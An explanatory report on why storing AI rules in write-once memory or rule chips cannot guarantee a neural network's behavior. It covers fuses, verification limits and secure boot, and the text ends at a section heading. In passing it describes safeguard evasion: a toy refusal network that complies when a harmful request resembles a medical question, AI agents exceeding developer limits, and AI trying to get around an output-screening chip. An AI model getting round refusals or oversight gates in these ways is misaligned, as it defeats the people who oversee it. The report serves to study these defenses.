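# Why Write-Once Storage of Rules Cannot Guarantee the Behavior of Learned Systems

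## Write-once memory, learned weights and the proposal to put AI rules in hardware

Write-once memory is computer storage whose contents nobody can change once written. Chip makers use it for start-up code and cryptographic keys, and financial firms use it for records that a regulator may ask to see. Over the past decade or so, a few writers have proposed putting rules of conduct for artificial intelligence (AI) into such memory, or directly into circuits, so that neither an intruder nor the AI itself could remove them.

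Storing AI rules in write-once memory is appealing because most protections on present AI systems are software or the product of training, and people can alter both. But whether a machine always acts on a rule that nobody can erase depends on how the machine works inside. An ordinary computer program will usually follow such a rule, but a neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI, may not.

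### Mask ROM, fuses and write-once disks

The strictest form of write-once memory is mask ROM (read-only memory), which gets its contents in the factory. Manufacturers make chips by shining light through patterned plates called photomasks, and in a mask ROM one of those plates carries the customer's data. Its pattern determines which transistors are connected, and each cell reads as a 1 or a 0 depending on that connection. No electrical signal can alter the data afterwards, because the data are the physical layout of the chip. Mistakes are just as permanent, so a company that ships a faulty mask ROM has to make a new mask, recall the product and replace the part in every unit.

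One-time programmable memory leaves the factory blank, and the device maker fills it once, often by driving enough current through microscopic fuses to break them. In the version that the chip maker Microchip documents, every bit starts at 0 and can change to 1 only once. This memory typically holds small amounts of data, such as calibration values, hardware settings, chip identifiers and keys. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, part of an open-source design for a security chip, states that the result of programming "cannot be reversed", unlike the contents of flash, the rewritable memory in phones and memory cards.

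According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, the controller checks that a location is blank before each write and returns an error if it is not. To close a section of the memory, the manufacturer writes a short fingerprint of its contents into a reserved slot, and the controller blocks further writing to that section from the next restart. The one deliberate exception is a special command that wipes the sections holding secrets by setting every bit to 1. A broken fuse stays broken, but it is physically possible to break the intact ones next to it, so this type of memory protects its contents better against rewriting than against destruction.

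The guide's memory map shows only about 16 kilobytes of one-time memory in total. More than half of that is room for patches to the chip's own mask ROM, so engineers who work with permanent code evidently expect to have to correct it.

Write-once disks do a similar job for records, in much larger quantities. The best-known user is the American securities industry. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that firms keeping electronic records once had to store them only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since January 2023, they may instead use ordinary storage with a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, complete enough to recreate the original. The regulator wanted the original record to be recoverable, and came to accept that immutability was only one way to achieve this.

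Newer media can keep such records much longer. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) describes a Microsoft system that writes data into glass with a laser and could preserve it for more than 10,000 years. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, lists immutability among the glass's selling points and says it is intended for archives.

All of these technologies prevent later software or a later user from overwriting particular bits. They do not prevent someone from physically replacing the chip or disk. The stored bits also have no effect until another component reads them, and that component determines what happens next.

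### Programs and neural networks

Consider a heater with its control program in mask ROM. One instruction compares the temperature with 90 degrees and, if the reading is higher, switches the heater off. The processor fetches that instruction on every pass and carries it out, because carrying out instructions is all a processor does. So whoever makes the instruction permanent makes the behavior permanent too, as long as the sensor, the switch and the processor work. (It will be the behavior that the programmer wrote, which may differ from the one the programmer had in mind.)

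A neural network also runs on a processor, but the program involved is short and much the same whatever the task. Most of it is multiplication and addition. A single unit of the network takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ and computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The numbers w₁ to wₙ and b are weights, and everything particular to the network is in them. Units feed other units, layer upon layer. In a language model, the type of network behind chatbots, the input is text in numerical form and the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

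The behavior of such a system therefore results from billions of weights acting together on its input. The weights contain no line reading "do not injure a human being" that an engineer could burn into a fuse. Size is a lesser difficulty. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes, a million times the one-time memory on the OpenTitan chip. With enough silicon, a manufacturer could etch every weight permanently, but the network would still compute the same function as before, including any faults.

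Nobody writes weights by hand. They come from training, a long series of small corrections. The developer starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures how far its output is from the desired one with a single number, the loss L. Software then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After an enormous number of these steps, the network performs well on the examples and, if training succeeds, on similar inputs. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a finished model, usually with far less data. Developers use it to train safeguards into a model, such as a tendency to refuse to help with a crime, and they also add separate filters. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, and anyone may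 download and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

Two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, work on a file of weights as they do on any other file. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file. The common formula SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the file is a one-line note or a model of many gigabytes, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. To make a digital signature, the signer combines the hash with a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved that hash. Together, the hash and signature establish integrity, which means that the data are exactly as they were when approved, and neither calculation involves running the network.

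### From Asimov's laws to rule chips

Nearly all proposals to put AI rules in hardware go back to Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 short story "Runaround" set out three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. In the fiction, the laws are part of the robot's artificial brain. Roger Clarke's history of the laws cites another author who wrote in 1944 of "built-in unquestioning obedience".

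Asimov's three laws are a weak precedent for engineers. In *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots*, Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) call the laws primarily a literary device and know of few if any efforts to implement them. In *Asimov for lawmakers*, De Cooman and Petit (2022) note that many emerging AI laws mention the three laws, although Asimov's stories are about the three laws failing. In "Runaround", for example, a robot on a mining job gets stuck between obeying an order and protecting itself.

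In September 2026 the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss urged the leading AI laboratories to "hardcode" Asimov's laws of robotics into their models at once. Novak (2026) replied in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, focusing on the meaning of "harm". An AI agent that empties people's bank accounts injures nobody physically, at least at first, but its victims soon cannot buy food. If "harm" is read broadly enough to cover this, the law against harming people may also forbid a good deal of ordinary business. A more basic problem is that a network of learned weights has no obvious place to hardcode the laws.

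In an interview with Faggella (2015), in *Hard-Wired AI*, the physicist Louis Del Monte, who had led microelectronics work at IBM and Honeywell, proposed expressing Asimov's laws, and whatever else humanity thinks important, in solid-state circuits that would filter a machine's actions. His worry came from a 2009 Swiss experiment, which Emerj's *Why We Must Hardwire AI* recounts in more detail. Researchers gave robots a light to signal that they had found food, and copied the programs of the most successful robots into each new generation. A robot that lit up attracted others, which pushed it aside and made it lose points. By about the fiftieth generation some robots had stopped signaling, and by the two-hundredth all of them had.

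Del Monte inferred that advanced machines may acquire aims of their own, and that the protection should therefore be built into hardware. The experiment supports the first claim on a small scale, because selection produced behavior that nobody had programmed. It provides no evidence about the second claim, because it included no rule circuit.

Del Monte called the circuits "Asimov chips". Each would run through a decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether an action would harm a human being. Del Monte conceded some probability of error but thought that a machine with such a chip could shake a person's hand without crushing it. Grip force is an easy case because a simple circuit can compare it with a limit. Predicting whether a bank transfer or a paragraph of chemistry will lead to harm would probably require a learned model inside the chip, which would bring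 back the uncertainty the chip was meant to remove.

*The AI Threat SciFi Predicted Is Right On Our Doorstep*, a 2026 opinion article by Mike Fredenburg for The Epoch Times, gives the fullest version of the idea. Fredenburg grants that Asimov's laws are inadequate and that building equivalents into hardware will be hard, but argues for trying because software has a record of breaches, such as Equifax in 2017 and SolarWinds in 2020. The article reasons that intruders can modify anything people can modify, and that AI systems are themselves becoming skilled at intrusion. Fredenburg would therefore etch the rules into application-specific integrated circuits, chips that do one job, and make these the only route from an AI system to the outside world. The AI could think, plan and simulate at full speed. The chip would check a result only when it was about to leave the system, and then let it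 through or stop it. Changing the rules would mean designing and manufacturing a new chip, which is slow, expensive and difficult to hide.

Fredenburg also recognizes that an optional safeguard offers no protection against developers who leave it out. The legal half of the plan would therefore make the screening layer a standard part of every processor and impose ruinous fines and prison terms for running AI without it. Governments that did so would face sanctions or even military action. Del Monte had similarly looked to treaties modeled on those for nuclear and biological weapons.

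*AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, by L. Rafael Reif, an electrical engineer and former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a code for AI that is short enough to memorize. Its tone is sometimes close to that of the hardware proposal, but Reif would put the rules into training, where he thinks most of them already are. The sample rules are that humanity keeps ultimate authority over AI, and that AI must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. The code would mainly benefit the public, since people who know a rule by heart can tell when an AI has broken it, which is hardly true of the long documents that AI companies publish now. Reif thinks consensus is missing, not technology, but concedes that AI agents do not always stay within the limits their developers set. A short code would make such lapses easier to identify, but would not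 obviously make them less frequent.

### Obeying a rule and passing a gate

"Hardwired rules" can refer to two different designs. For example, an engineer might want to limit how hard a robot arm controlled by a neural network can grip. The engineer could store the sentence "never grip harder than 50 newtons" in mask ROM and feed it to the network along with every command. The sentence would be permanent, but the arm would stay within the limit only if the network's computation produced an output that did so. Or the engineer could put a circuit between the network and the motor that cuts the current at the level corresponding to 50 newtons. That circuit is a gate, a component outside the model that every action must pass before it takes effect. It works the same way whether the network has learned the rule, processed it incorrectly or never received it.

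Reif's code is a rule for the model to obey, while Del Monte's filter is a gate. Fredenburg's chip is also partly a gate, but Fredenburg would also train the AI with rewards for sending its actions through the chip and severe penalties for trying to get around it. This training is unnecessary if the chip is the only way out. If there is another way out, safety depends on what the model has learned, and the chip's permanence does not help. Adding the training as a second line of defense is sensible engineering, but it is an ordinary trained safeguard, and the chip does not make it more reliable.

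The difference matters most when somebody promises a guarantee. In this report, a "guarantee" of behavior is an assurance that a stated rule holds for every input within stated conditions. For the arm, the rule would be that grip force never exceeds 50 newtons, and the conditions would be that the limiting circuit is intact, correctly calibrated and the only path to the motor. Under those conditions, the rule would hold for every command the network could issue.

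Good test results are weaker than a guarantee of behavior. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of 1,000 fragments. A laboratory that has tried a billion of them without a failure has good evidence about similar inputs but no guarantee about the rest. A guarantee of integrity can cover every bit of a 16-gigabyte file, but it establishes only that the file is unchanged, not how a system using it will behave.

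## Why a stored rule does not bind a neural network

A stored rule affects a machine only through the component that reads it. The heater's processor carries out its stored instruction the same way every time. If the rule is an English sentence and the machine is a neural network, the network must read the rule itself, and its weights determine what effect the rule has.

A developer can apply a stored rule to a neural network in two ways, either by including it in the input whenever the model runs or by using it as a target during training. Either way, the network's behavior can vary even if the stored rule never changes.

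### Rules in the input and rules in training

Chatbot developers usually put standing rules in a block of text that software places ahead of the user's message. Suppose a developer stores this block in mask ROM. Each time someone uses the chatbot, software copies the block into working memory, converts it into numbers, appends the numbers for the user's message, and runs the whole sequence through the network. The network multiplies both sets of numbers by the same weights. Markers in the text show which part came from the developer, but the markers are also input, and only training gives them any effect. The ROM therefore fixes the text of the rules, but the weights determine how much that text changes the output.

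Ranking the rules does not avoid this problem, because the ranking is also text. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) concerns models that judge whether an answer breaks a set of rules, each with one of five levels of authority. No developer or user may override a rule at the top level, called root, so these rules are about as close to immutable as written instructions can be. But the same instructions tell the model to set a rule aside if following it would go against the wording or the purpose of a higher-ranked rule, and a learned model has to work out that purpose.

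How well a model follows rules in its input therefore has to be measured. *StateWise* (2026) reports a test in which a small model with eight billion weights followed 79% of the constraints in force during a conversation. The share fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth. A stronger model would probably do better, but the improvement would come from its weights.

When a rule serves as a training target, its storage matters even less. The developer uses the rule to write example answers, or has people or another AI grade answers against it, and then trains the network on the results. The finished network does not consult the stored rule, so destroying the chip that holds it would not change any output.

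*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training on three such documents, called constitutions, which contain the same five rules but differ in the reason for following them. One gives no reason. Another states that the rules bind simply because the constitution assigns them, and that a rule with no visible point "binds exactly as firmly" as one whose point is obvious. That statement is training material like the rest of the document. It may well make the model more obedient, but only by changing the weights, and researchers then have to test how obedient the model has become.

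### Two conditions for a guarantee

Let A be the weights that a developer has approved, B the weights now running on some machine, and f(A, x) the output that weights A produce for input x. A guarantee that the running model obeys a rule needs proof of two things:

1. f(A, x) obeys the rule for every relevant input x (the behavior condition).
2. B = A (the integrity condition).

If both hold, f(B, x) equals f(A, x) for every input, so the running model obeys the rule too. (Here f includes the software that runs the network and picks each word fragment, so an integrity check has to cover that software as well.)

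Write-once memory and digital signatures satisfy only the integrity condition, because neither depends on how the network behaves. If the approved weights break the rule on some input, the signature is still valid and write-once memory keeps those weights unchanged.

The behavior condition is easy to overlook because ordinary devices often satisfy it so easily. An engineer can read the heater's one comparison, see that it covers every temperature, and move on to tampering. People who propose rule chips seem to expect the same of neural networks, but nobody can establish the behavior condition for a network by reading its weights.

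### A toy network that refuses

Consider a very small network that decides whether to refuse a request. Its earlier layers produce two numbers: h, the request's resemblance to known harmful requests, and p, its resemblance to medical questions. The last unit computes

s = 3h − 2p − 1

and the network refuses if s exceeds 0. Resemblance to a medical question lowers the score because the training examples included many patients and nurses with good reasons to ask about dangerous substances. The developer has also stored the sentence "Refuse harmful requests" in mask ROM.

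| Case | Weight on h | h | p | s | Result | Signature on weights still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Refuses | Yes |
| Harmful request that resembles a medical question | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | Complies | Yes |
| Plainly harmful request, altered weight | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | Complies | No |

The rule in ROM is the same in every row. When the harmful request resembles a medical question, the network complies even though its weights are the approved ones, so the integrity condition holds but the behavior condition fails. Changing the weight on h from 3 to 0.9 violates the integrity condition, and a machine that checks signatures could refuse to run the altered network. Etching the 3 into silicon would prevent that change, but the network would still comply with the harmful request that resembles a medical question.

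A network this small allows a proof about its behavior. Suppose the relevant inputs are those with h of at least 1 and p between 0 and 0.9. The lowest possible score is then 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, so the network refuses all of these infinitely many inputs. If p can reach 1, the lowest score is 0 and refusal is no longer guaranteed.

Even the successful proof is about h and p, which other layers produce. The developer cared about harm, and h is just the network's learned estimate of it. A harmful request in unfamiliar words might get h = 0.2 and p = 0, which gives s = −0.4, and the network would comply. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only requests with h of at least 1.

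### Interpreting a rule

To apply a rule about harm, a person or system has to decide which cases count as harm. *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) begins with an example from the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three sons not to enter the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. She had no rule about the daisies on the dining table, and the boys ate them.

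A longer list would have saved the daisies, but Seo and Thorson think there is a more fundamental problem than missing entries. They take up an argument by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher shows a child the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks the child to go on in the same way. The child correctly continues with 12, 14, 16, 18, 20. When asked to start from 1000, the child writes 1000, 1004, 1008 and insists that this follows the same rule, which is to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. The child's earlier answers fit this rule and infinitely many others.

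The teacher might write the rule as a computer program and define following the rule as matching the program's output. Seo and Thorson reply that the code depends on further rules about what code means, and that a real computer can contain design errors or break down. In their view, the practice of a community whose members correct one another determines which continuation is correct. They therefore distinguish merely rule-governed behavior, like the fall of a rock, from rule following, in which mistakes are possible and other people can point them out.

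In its strongest form, the argument applies to heaters as well as neural networks, yet nobody concludes that heaters are unpredictable. Chip designers publish what each instruction does and agree on what counts as a fault, so the community that the argument requires already exists for chips. Seo and Thorson note that there may be no such widely agreed community for ethical rules.

A more modest version of the argument is a fact about machine learning. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with countless functions, so two networks can agree on every example and differ on other inputs, much as the child and the teacher agree until 1000. Storing the rule's wording permanently does not select the function its author had in mind.

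Seo and Thorson also argue that communities revise their ethical rules through discussion, so rules fixed inside an AI will gradually diverge from the community's. They doubted that the language models of 2022 could take part in such discussion. That doubt is much less convincing now that people argue with chatbots about rules every day and developers retrain models on human judgments. But the worry about drift still applies to a rule stored in mask ROM, because discussion cannot change the stored text.

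Clear wording is not always enough either. On September 26, 1983, Soviet computers reported five American missiles on their way. Military protocol required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to pass any apparent launch up the chain of command. The order needed hardly any interpretation, but Petrov questioned whether it should apply at all. He suspected a malfunction and reported that instead, which turned out to be correct.

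### Repairing Asimov's laws with definitions

Tait (2025), in *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, takes the opposite view, that the flaws in Asimov's laws come from vague language and a lack of rigor, and that exact definitions can remove them. If "harm" includes annoyance, for example, a robot that must prevent all harm may be unable to do anything. Tait's revised First Law instead sets a limit on the damage that an AI may expect an action to cause to any one person. In slightly simplified notation, the expected damage from action a to person i is

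d(a, i) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) r(a, i, t) dt ]

Here r is the rate of physical and psychological damage at time t, T is how far ahead the AI must look, λ makes later damage count for less, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. d must stay below a threshold X unless the person has given valid consent. The AI is not allowed to offset serious damage to one person against small benefits to many.

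This improves on the original. Mild annoyance falls below the threshold, so the robot can act. Tait also covers cases where every option is bad, such as when two cars are sinking in a river and a robot can reach only one. The formula first compares the worst damage to any individual under each option. Somebody drowns whatever the robot does, so the options tie. The formula then compares total damage, which is lower if the robot rescues the people in one car than if it does nothing.

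The definitions still leave the hardest part, predicting damage, to the AI. Tait explains that "expected" damage is damage the AI can reasonably predict. Suppose the limit X is 1 and an action might cause 10 units of damage. A system that puts the probability at 1% calculates an expected damage of 0.1 and may proceed, while one that puts it at 50% calculates 5 and must not. Both have applied the same law correctly. In a modern AI system, learned weights would produce the estimates of probability and damage, so an exact formula applied to those estimates guarantees a limit only on predicted harm, and actual harm can still exceed it.

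Tait's proposal is also a poor fit for write-once storage. It lets legal authorities set the threshold, the time horizon and the exact order of priorities, so that these values can differ between countries and change over time. A permanent copy would either omit the values or prevent them from being changed.

The paper's two versions of the Second Law contradict each other. In the prose version, an AI ranks conflicting requests by the authority of the person asking, then by efficiency, then by which came first. In the formal version, timing comes before efficiency. If two people of equal authority make conflicting requests, a less efficient one at noon and a more efficient one at one o'clock, the AI would prioritize the later request under the prose version but the earlier one under the formal version. An editor can easily correct this in a paper, but if a manufacturer had etched both versions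 into a chip, the contradiction would be permanent.

Tait argues that the revised laws are auditable, because anyone with a formal model of the system's predictions could calculate whether its actions comply. No one has such a model for a large neural network. Tait also describes the laws as an external filter on actions, which would not rely on the main model to obey them. The filter would still need a reliable way to predict harm, the same difficulty that Del Monte's Asimov chip faced.

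Detailed definitions help in practice. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes written specifications for sorting conversations into categories such as harassment. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines, and its writers kept each rule because removing it would leave some borderline case unresolved. A language model reads the whole document for every conversation. The added detail leaves less room for interpretation, but a learned model still has to interpret the rules.

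### Rice's theorem and a fixed network

Even if everyone agreed on a computable definition of harm, a developer would still have to prove the behavior condition, and some writers argue that this is impossible in principle. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953). As *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) states it, every nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines is undecidable. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory. A property is extensional if it depends only on what a program computes, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

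Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, sketch why this applies to AI safety. Suppose a perfect verifier could read any program and determine whether all its outputs are acceptable. A programmer could then write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The program would produce an unacceptable output if the verdict was "acceptable", and only acceptable outputs if the verdict was "unacceptable". The verifier would be wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

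This proof assumes that the verifier must handle every possible program, but a developer needs an answer about one particular network. As Melo and colleagues point out, an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes. If its input is L bits long, Rice's theorem does not prevent a computer from checking, in principle, the output for each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs. In practice this would take too long, since even 1,000 word fragments allow the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs mentioned earlier.

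*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For idealized transformer encoders that accept inputs of any length, no algorithm can always determine whether some input leads to a particular output. An algorithm does exist if inputs have a maximum length, or if the encoder uses fixed-width numbers as real hardware does, but in the worst case it may take too long to be practical.

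*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defends a stronger impossibility claim and criticizes Melo and colleagues for relying on finite machines. It still grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though perhaps not within any practical amount of time. It argues that safety is undecidable for the class of all finite systems taken together and for systems that keep modifying themselves.

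A network with its weights in mask ROM belongs to neither group. Permanence would therefore be an advantage if someone managed to prove that a frozen network obeys a rule, because the weights could not later change and make the proof obsolete.

### How far formal verification has come

Formal verification means proving a property of a system mathematically, without trying inputs one by one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the usual task for a neural network as showing that every input in one region produces an output in another. The short calculation for the toy network, with h at least 1 and p at most 0.9, was such a proof.

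*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that verifying a network would reduce to linear programming, a standard problem that computers solve quickly, if the network only multiplied inputs by weights and added the results. The difficulty comes from functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For any given pattern of units that pass their number on and units that output zero, the network is a linear formula, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

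Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies the task as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves comparable hardness even for networks only four units wide with a single number as input.

These results describe the worst case, and verification tools often do much better. These tools calculate a range that the output cannot leave, as in the toy example. If the range is too wide to settle the question, they divide the problem, either by splitting the input region or by separating the cases where a certain unit passes or blocks, and repeat the calculation on each piece.

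Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen verification tools performed in July 2026. The best, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. In 1,982 it proved that the network had the required property, and in the other 1,182 it found an input that violated it. The runner-up solved 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, so verification tools may now improve quickly.

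The 94% success rate applies to tasks that participants proposed and voted for with time limits in mind. One well-known set involves 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, about 13,000 weights and only five inputs. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, but the competition included only 18 tasks for it, and some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers had about 70,000 weights because their designers made them shallow and narrow enough to verify.

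Most of the properties concern small changes to an input, such as whether a network gives an image the same label when every pixel shifts slightly. Proving even this can be difficult. One network in the competition, trained specifically to make proofs easier, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but a tool could certify only 66.0% as both correct and safe from small changes. The winning tool also returned one result that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, and another leading tool returned 94 such results. Ladner and colleagues conclude that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

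safeNLP is the task set closest to a rule about language. It includes recognizing when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and handling medical questions. An existing language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights then sorts these lists into two classes. The researchers generated variations of each sentence, drew the smallest box containing all their lists, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. No proof covers the language model that produces the numbers. A new phrasing may also land outside the box, like the harmful request with h = 0.2 in the toy example.

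Work on complete language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs about a transformer's internal workings, valid near particular inputs, to models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most defenses for language models, including training on human feedback, still have no provable guarantees. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will eventually be feasible for models with billions of weights.

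*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a full-sized model's probability of giving a harmful answer to one fixed prompt is at least a certain value. The method searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities to get this minimum. A guarantee of obedience would instead require proof that the probability is zero for every relevant prompt, and Nazeri and colleagues note that it is rarely exactly zero. They also have to take the definition of harm from elsewhere, whether from a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators.

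Even after solving all these problems, a verifier needs the weights to stay fixed. Wurm considers the case where a fault or an attacker can shift each weight within a very small range. Verification then becomes harder in theory, even for networks without ReLU or any similar function, which are otherwise easy to verify. Protecting the weights from change is therefore worthwhile, and computer engineers have well-developed methods for it, starting with the hardware.

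## Hardware roots of trust and signed firmware

Firmware is the software that starts and controls a device's hardware. It runs before the operating system, so an intruder who alters it can change everything that loads afterwards, including the programs meant to detect intruders. Engineers defend firmware by making each stage of the start-up check the next one. No earlier stage can check the first, so it belongs to the root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that a system must trust without checking.

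The US standards institute NIST explains in its draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) that a root of trust must work correctly because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Manufacturers usually protect it by making it immutable or by verifying every change before it takes effect.

### From power-on to the operating system

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a typical case:

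1. When someone turns on an iPhone, the processor runs the Boot ROM, code that became part of the chip during manufacture. This code contains a public key belonging to Apple.
2. The Boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs.
3. iBoot checks the signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and runs it.

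If iBoot fails its check, the phone goes into a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. The phone's radio and its Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects keys and fingerprints, check their own software in a similar way.

Apple can put its key in the ROM because it designs the chip and signs the software. A company that sells one chip to many device makers cannot do this, since each customer signs with a different key. Each customer can instead store a hash of its public key in one-time fuses and supply the full key with the firmware. Regenscheid describes this procedure for updates, and it also works at start-up. The device hashes the key it has received and compares the result with the stored hash. It uses the key to check the firmware's signature only if the two hashes match. Together, these checks detect a substituted key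 or altered firmware.

The hash also saves space. A SHA-384 hash takes 48 bytes, while a public key for ML-DSA-87, a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, takes 2,592. The key would fill about a sixth of the one-time programmable memory on the OpenTitan chip.

Fuses often also hold settings, including whether secure boot is on. Anyone who could rewrite the key hash or this setting could make the device run code of their choice, so MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs security weaknesses, advises chip makers to lock this memory after filling it. As with the heater, an ordinary program reads the stored value, so write-once memory does guarantee something about behavior.

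### Recording what has loaded

Secure boot blocks code that lacks an approved signature, while measured boot records which code has loaded, approved or not. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, the machine should ideally hash every piece of software before running it. The machine sends each hash, called a measurement, to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with its own protected storage.

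The TPM keeps measurements in special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of them. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two values end to end. A real register holds too many digits to follow by hand, but a toy version works the same way. In this version, every measurement is a two-digit number and H is the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, and the approved bootloader, kernel and system software have the measurements 12, 34 and 56. The first step joins 00 and 12 to make 0012, which leaves a remainder of 12. The next joins 12 and 34 to make 1234, which leaves 70. The last joins 70 and 56 to make 7056, which leaves 72.

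| Start-up sequence | Register after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code (12, 34, 56) | 12 | 70 | 72 |
| Altered kernel (12, 35, 56) | 12 | 71 | 75 |
| Approved code in the wrong order (34, 12, 56) | 34 | 17 | 10 |

The altered kernel changes the final value from 72 to 75, even though stage 3 is exactly the approved software, because the register carries the earlier change forward. Loading the approved pieces in a different order also changes the final value.

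The toy formula is easy to cheat. The altered kernel could report 53 for stage 3 instead of 56, and the register would still end at the expected value of 72. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that produces a chosen final value would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, more than any computer could make. According to Arthur and Challener in *Platform Configuration Registers*, this is why nobody can remove a measurement from the record.

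Each stage must also measure the next before running it. An altered kernel can submit false measurements for whatever loads later, but by then the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own hash. If the code that makes the first measurement falsifies it, however, the whole record is worthless. Measured boot therefore depends on a root of trust as much as secure boot does.

The machine keeps running when a register holds an unexpected value, which has an effect only if something depends on it. For example, the owner can set the TPM to release the key to an encrypted disk only when the registers hold certain values. The TPM can also sign the values and send them to somebody else, which is the basis of attestation. In both cases, someone has to maintain a list of acceptable values, because every legitimate update changes the result. The final value can't be used to tell which stage changed,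 so machines usually also keep an ordinary log of the individual measurements. Anyone can check the log by running it through the formula and comparing the result with the value in the register.

A cryptographic method built into a chip can become obsolete long before the chip wears out. The TPM 1.2 standard, for example, used the hash function SHA-1, which security engineers no longer consider safe. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM standard, released the current edition, Version 185, in March 2026 (Trusted Computing Group, *TPM 2.0 Library*). This version adds two cryptographic methods because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the older ones (Trusted Computing Group, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026).

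### Keys that depend on the code

The same consortium has a second way to record what a machine has loaded, called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). DICE does not need a separate TPM. It starts from a secret number unique to each chip and derives a new secret for every layer of software. In simplified form:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(next code))

HMAC computes a hash from its input and a secret key. The calculation resembles the TPM's register update, but it starts from a secret value, so an outsider who knows all the code still cannot compute the results. Each layer uses its secret to generate a signing key pair, and the layer below signs a certificate for the new public key.

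If somebody alters the second layer, its hash changes, which changes its secret and keys and those of every later layer. The altered software can still sign messages, but not with the original's key.

This works only if each layer withholds its own secret from the next one. Otherwise the later code could calculate keys meant for other software. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust specification, for example, hardware decrypts the chip's secret at power-on, uses it to derive the first keys and erases it immediately. The calculation of keys for the first layer of firmware also includes the chip's security state, so opening the chip's debugging functions changes its keys even when the code stays the same.

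### NIST's guidance and Caliptra

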